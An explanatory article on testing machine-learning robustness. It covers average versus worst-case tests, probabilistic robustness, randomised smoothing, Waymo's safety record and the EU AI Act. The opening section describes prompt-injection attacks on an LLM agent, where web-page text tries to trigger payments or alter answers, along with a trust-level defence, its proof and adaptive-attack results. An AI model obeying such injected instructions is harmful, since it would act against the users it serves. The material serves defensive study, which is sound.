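Suppose the four levels are numbered from 4 down to 1, and a payment requires level 3. If a user's request (level 3) and an instruction on a web page (level 1) together control the payment, the payment gets the lower level, 1, and the code blocks it. The wording of the web page makes no difference, because text can't raise its own trust level.

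Shkolnikov proved that untrusted input can't change the task or authorise an action. A program checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found no exceptions, and a further argument extends the result to any number of inputs. The proof covers every permitted attack, as formal verification of an image classifier does, but it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

The system also has a defence for the text of its answers, though this part has no proof. The model first rewrites untrusted material as plain statements without commands, then answers with each source labelled by its trust level. Shkolnikov tested both parts with a Gemma 4 26B model and used a different model to write the adaptive attacks. Some attackers had a reconstruction of the defence, while others saw only the answers. Each kind of attacker faced 30 test cases with a budget of ten.

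| What the attacker tried to change | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The task or an outside action | No violations | No violations |
| The text of the answer | 94% stopped | 87% stopped |

The fall from 94% to 87% could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the adaptive result runs from 70% to 95%. The attackers made only 12 attempts to trigger an action, so the proof is stronger evidence for that part than the attempts are.

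The guarantee doesn't cover whether an answer is correct or follows the user's wishes. In one failure, the system was supposed to summarise the relationship between two characters and wrote a haiku instead. A false statement from a web page could also reach the user, who might act on it. Similarly, the code controls whether the system may email a summary, but doesn't guarantee that the summary is accurate.

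The proof also assumes that the operator is honest, that every input has the right trust level, and that attackers haven't tampered with the code that checks and carries out actions. If any of these assumptions is false, an attack could get through. The guarantee holds even if the model is unreliable or malicious.

Such limits can make an agent less useful when it needs outside information to decide what to do. Le and colleagues tested DRIFT, another system that restricts tools and keeps untrusted content from controlling the agent. On the AgentDojo benchmark, DRIFT reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 49% to 3.7%, and the agent completed 87% of ordinary tasks, compared with 90% without DRIFT. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, DRIFT reduced attack success from 33% to 2%, but the agent completed 28% of ordinary tasks, down from 73%.

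## Which test suits which use?

A test should reproduce whatever is likely to make the system fail in use. Sensor noise and weather are not chosen to make the system fail, so the useful measure is its average accuracy under realistic conditions. Fraudsters and malware authors search for inputs that the system gets wrong, so testers have to search for them too. Many systems face both problems and need both kinds of test.

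| Use | Likely source of failure | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Factory camera that inspects parts | Sensor noise, lighting | Average accuracy over the conditions in that factory |
| Medical image classifier at a new hospital | Different scanners and patients | Accuracy on images from that hospital |
| Fraud, malware and content filters | People trying to get past the filter | Adaptive attack limited to what those people can do |
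| Face recognition that unlocks a phone | Poor light, and thieves | Both average accuracy and an attack |

Accuracy on last year's fraud is only a fixed test, because fraudsters change their methods once a filter blocks them.

### Weighting the conditions

An average depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a security camera detects intruders at different rates in different weather, and two towns buy it:

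| Weather | Detection rate | Share of nights, coastal town | Share of nights, mountain town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| Rain | 95% | 9% | 10% |
| Snow | 60% | 1% | 20% |

The average detection rate is 98.3% in the coastal town and 90.8% in the mountain town. Corruption benchmarks weight every kind of damage equally, so a buyer should recalculate the average using how often each kind occurs locally.

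If a burglar waits for snow, the camera detects the burglar 60% of the time in both towns, so neither average applies. That burglar has not even altered the picture. Someone who can study the software and choose clothing to fool it might be detected even less often, and testers could only find out how much less by attacking the software themselves.

### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Both results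 are averages over ordinary driving.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, also citing an incident in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. According to the company, the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they don't affect its injury-crash rate.

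Good average performance over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a self-driving car will handle an unusual condition such as a closed freeway. California will keep its restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which requires tests in those conditions.

Even for ordinary driving, the evidence has limits. If some kind of failure had never occurred in 270 million miles, we could be 95% confident that its rate was below about one in 90 million miles. This assumes that the cars, the software and the mix of roads stay the same. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles.

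Neither the crash record nor the construction closure measures resistance to an attacker. An attacker can create a rare situation on purpose, so its frequency in normal traffic is a poor guide to the risk. Someone could set out false traffic cones, cover a sign or interfere with the remote staff who help cars in difficulty. The 8/255 test would not reproduce these attacks either, because a person in the street can't control individual pixels in a car's camera image. A more suitable test would have hired attackers try such methods on a closed track, and again after major software updates.

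### Robustness to most changes

Some measures fall between average and worst-case accuracy. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ask that all but a small share of random changes be harmless. An image passes at tolerance $\rho$ if

$$P_{\delta\sim Q}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\ge 1-\rho$$

At $\rho=0.01$, an image passes if the network correctly classifies at least 99% of its randomly changed copies. The score is the share of images that pass. This is stricter than an average, which can stay high when a few images fail half the time but many others never fail.

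Robey and colleagues train for this by drawing random changes to each image and adjusting the network using those with the highest loss. With 100 draws and a tolerance of 5%, they use roughly the five worst. The table compares their network with two others on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average in random noise | Images that withstand 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
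|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| On the worst random changes | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

The method produced the best score for probabilistic robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under attack.

A calculation for a flat decision boundary shows how both can be true. Suppose the random changes are spread evenly over all changes up to 1 unit long in 3,072 dimensions. A random change typically moves the image only about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018 units, directly toward or away from the boundary. If the boundary is 0.042 units from the image, 99% of the changes are harmless, and at 0.086 units all but about one in a million are. An attacker allowed changes of the same length can cross any boundary less than 1 unit away.

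Robey and colleagues proved a related result for a simple problem with two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. As the number of dimensions rises, the accuracy lost by resisting most changes to the input shrinks towards zero, but the accuracy lost by resisting all of them does not. They take this as evidence that adversarial training gives up too much accuracy to protect against rare events. That is a good argument when the changes come from a noisy sensor, but an attacker looks for those rare events.

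Probabilistic robustness limits a weak attacker who submits random changes without learning from the results. On an image that passes at $\rho=0.01$, each try has at most a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one try succeeds can become high over many tries.

### A sliding scale from average to worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a measure that moves continuously between the two:

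$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At $q=1$ this is the average loss. Raising the loss to a higher power $q$ gives more weight to the changes that cause the highest loss. If the loss is smooth, the result approaches the maximum loss as $q$ goes to infinity.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 equally likely changes produce a loss of 0.1 and the other produces a loss of 10. The measure is 0.11 at $q=1$, 5.0 at $q=10$ and 9.3 at $q=100$. If the high loss occurs only once in $10^{190}$ changes, as in the earlier linear example, the measure at $q=100$ is only 0.13. At any fixed $q$, the measure can miss an error that is rare enough.

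Simple sampling estimates the measure badly at large $q$ because it seldom finds the high-loss changes that affect it most. Rice and colleagues instead use a random walk that follows the gradient and increasingly favours these changes. At $q=1{,}000$, their method gave an estimate of 4.99 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with 1.22 from simple sampling. The changes were limited to 0.03 per pixel, slightly less than 8/255.

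| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| On random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The network trained on noise has the lowest loss at $q=10$, but the adversarially trained one is better at $q=100$, so which network looks best can depend on $q$. Robey and colleagues object that $q$ has no clear practical meaning, unlike a tolerance of 1%.

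The true value of the measure can't exceed the maximum loss, so a high value proves that harmful changes exist, but a low value doesn't rule them out. For the ordinary network, even at $q=1{,}000$ the measure was little more than a quarter of the loss that PGD found.

The gap was much smaller when Rice and colleagues only flipped, rotated, scaled and cropped the images. The measure at $q=1{,}000$ was 4.89 for an ordinary network, and the highest losses the random walk found averaged 5.63. With so few settings to vary, harmful combinations make up a larger share of the possibilities. Testers interested only in small rotations and crops can therefore get close to the worst case by sampling, which they can't do when varying 3,072 separate brightness values.

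### Does adversarial training help with noise?

PRBench, the source of the earlier ResNet-18 results, compares training methods on random and worst-case changes across 229 models. Its noise scores count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Every error matters to users of a noisy camera, so the table multiplies those scores by clean accuracy to estimate performance on all images.

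| Training of a ResNet-18 | Clean | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% |
| On the worst random changes | 89.9% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training also improves robustness to noise, and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed only at random changes. The table supports this for strong noise. In mild noise, however, the adversarially trained network makes more than twice as many errors as the one trained on noise, because its accuracy on clean inputs is much lower.

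PRBench counts only correctly classified images, which explains much of its disagreement with Robey and colleagues, who found that training on the worst random changes gave more probabilistic robustness than adversarial training. In PRBench, 92.6% of correctly classified images withstood 99% of random changes after training with their method, compared with 98.0% after adversarial training. Over all images, the figures are about 83% and 82%, respectively.

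Training on the worst random changes also appeared to mask gradients. The network kept 41.8% accuracy under ten steps of PGD but had 0% under AutoAttack.

### Randomised smoothing

Adding noise during classification can also give a guarantee against an attacker. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$. Given an image, $g$ makes many noisy copies, runs $f$ on each and returns the most common label.

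Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives the winning label in Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If $p$ is above one half, no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. For $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, so $R$ is 0.58 in L2 distance.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers with the same $p$ on the original image and look for the one that would lose the most votes after an attack. That classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the attack. The winning label therefore keeps at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$ of the votes after an attack of length $r$. In this example, its share starts at 99% and can fall to 91% after an attack of length 0.25, to 63% at 0.5 and to 50% at 0.58.

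In practice, nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that $p$ almost certainly exceeds. The guarantee then had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image. If the value was not above one half, the system abstained. On ImageNet, they chose the noise level to suit each radius:

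| L2 radius | $\sigma$ | Correct and guaranteed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger guarantees but makes the pictures harder to classify.

### Why the guarantee is small at 8/255

If each of an image's $d$ values changes by $\varepsilon$, the total change has an L2 length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The L2 radius must be at least that long to cover every change of up to $\varepsilon$ per value.

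| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Guarantee per value from a radius of 0.58 | 2.7/255 | 0.4/255 |
| Radius needed for 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

With $\sigma=0.25$, a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 would require $f$ to be wrong on at most about two noisy copies in a trillion. Confirming this for one image would take about four trillion copies, with $f$ giving every copy the same label. At $\sigma=1$, $f$ would need to be right on only 96% of copies, but the noise would be as large as the whole brightness range.

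Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that for a large class of noise distributions, the L-infinity guarantee shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of input values $d$ grows. With uniform noise of up to $b$ per value, the guarantee is always below $2b/d$. Even if a CIFAR-10 classifier were right on every copy with uniform noise of up to 8/255, that accuracy alone could guarantee its smoothed version only against changes of less than a hundredth of a brightness step. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the classifier's accuracy in noise. Methods that use more information about the classifier might do better, but one such method was 100 times slower.

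Cohen and colleagues point out that people can still recognize the content of larger images under more noise, so the noise level $\sigma$ can rise with resolution. This helps most against L2 attacks.

### Why this doesn't contradict the weakness of random tests

A random test measures how often $f$ is right near an image, but an attacker needs only one nearby image that $f$ gets wrong. The guarantee applies to $g$, which never relies on $f$'s answer for a single image. If an attacker finds an image that fools $f$, $g$ makes copies of it with fresh noise and takes a vote among $f$'s answers. The attack shifts all the noisy copies, so it can greatly lower the winning label's share of the vote, in the example from 99% to barely more than half. As long as the attack is shorter than $R$, the share still stays above one half and $g$'s answer doesn't change.

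The radius equals the earlier estimate of the distance to the nearest error, with error rate $\mu=1-p$. That estimate assumes a flat boundary when applied to $f$. A flat boundary is the worst case for $g$, so the formula gives a minimum distance whatever the boundary's actual shape. Someone who runs the random test and then deploys $f$ without the vote gets no guarantee.

Smoothing also has practical limits. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, but only 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image with 100 copies. An attacker can split the vote almost evenly with a change slightly smaller than $R$, which makes the system abstain. *LipNeXt* (2026) considers even rare false guarantees unacceptable where security is critical. The guarantee covers only changes to the pixel values smaller than $R$, so it doesn't apply when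 cropping or rotating an image changes them by more. *Position* (2025) argues in its subtitle that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security".

The method is still in use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies it to CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.25$ and 10,000 copies per image.

### How official texts draw the line

The European Union's AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults, and their cybersecurity should include measures against adversarial examples. Article 15(5) requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The Act therefore places resistance to adversarial examples under cybersecurity, although researchers usually call it "robustness".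 *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) instead distinguishes "adversarial" from "non-adversarial" robustness.

The article sets no attack budget or pass mark. It requires an "appropriate" level of protection and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A good score on noisy inputs would therefore not show that a system meets the requirement on attacks.

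These obligations do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish detailed standards.

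NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it excludes sensor noise and bad weather. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. An attack that alters inputs to a finished model is an evasion attack.

### Is it worth preparing for attackers who may never come?

Critics object that worst-case methods take extra effort and sacrifice accuracy to guard against events that may never happen. Rice and colleagues suggest that most people want something between worst-case and average-case robustness. In PRBench, adversarial training lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 11 points and took ten times as long as ordinary training.

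Those figures allow a rough calculation. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. The ordinary network is right on 94.85% of clean images and no attacked ones, and the adversarially trained network on 83.83% and 46.34%. They make equally many errors when

$$11.02\,(1-a)=46.34\,a$$

which gives $a=0.19$. If every error does the same harm, the adversarially trained network is the better choice only when attackers alter more than 19% of inputs. Few systems face that many attacks.

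But errors rarely do equal harm. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to 0.24%, or about one input in 420. The share of inputs that are attacks also depends on the defence, because fraudsters who find a method that works will use it again and tell others.

The objection also applies mainly to training. Testing a network against an attacker takes expert time and computing power, but it doesn't change the network, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. If the test reveals a weakness, the owner can decide against adversarial training and instead restrict who may submit inputs, limit the number of attempts or have a person check the most important decisions. A factory whose camera sees only its own parts can reasonably skip the test, but the owner of a fraud filter can't assume that nobody will attack it.
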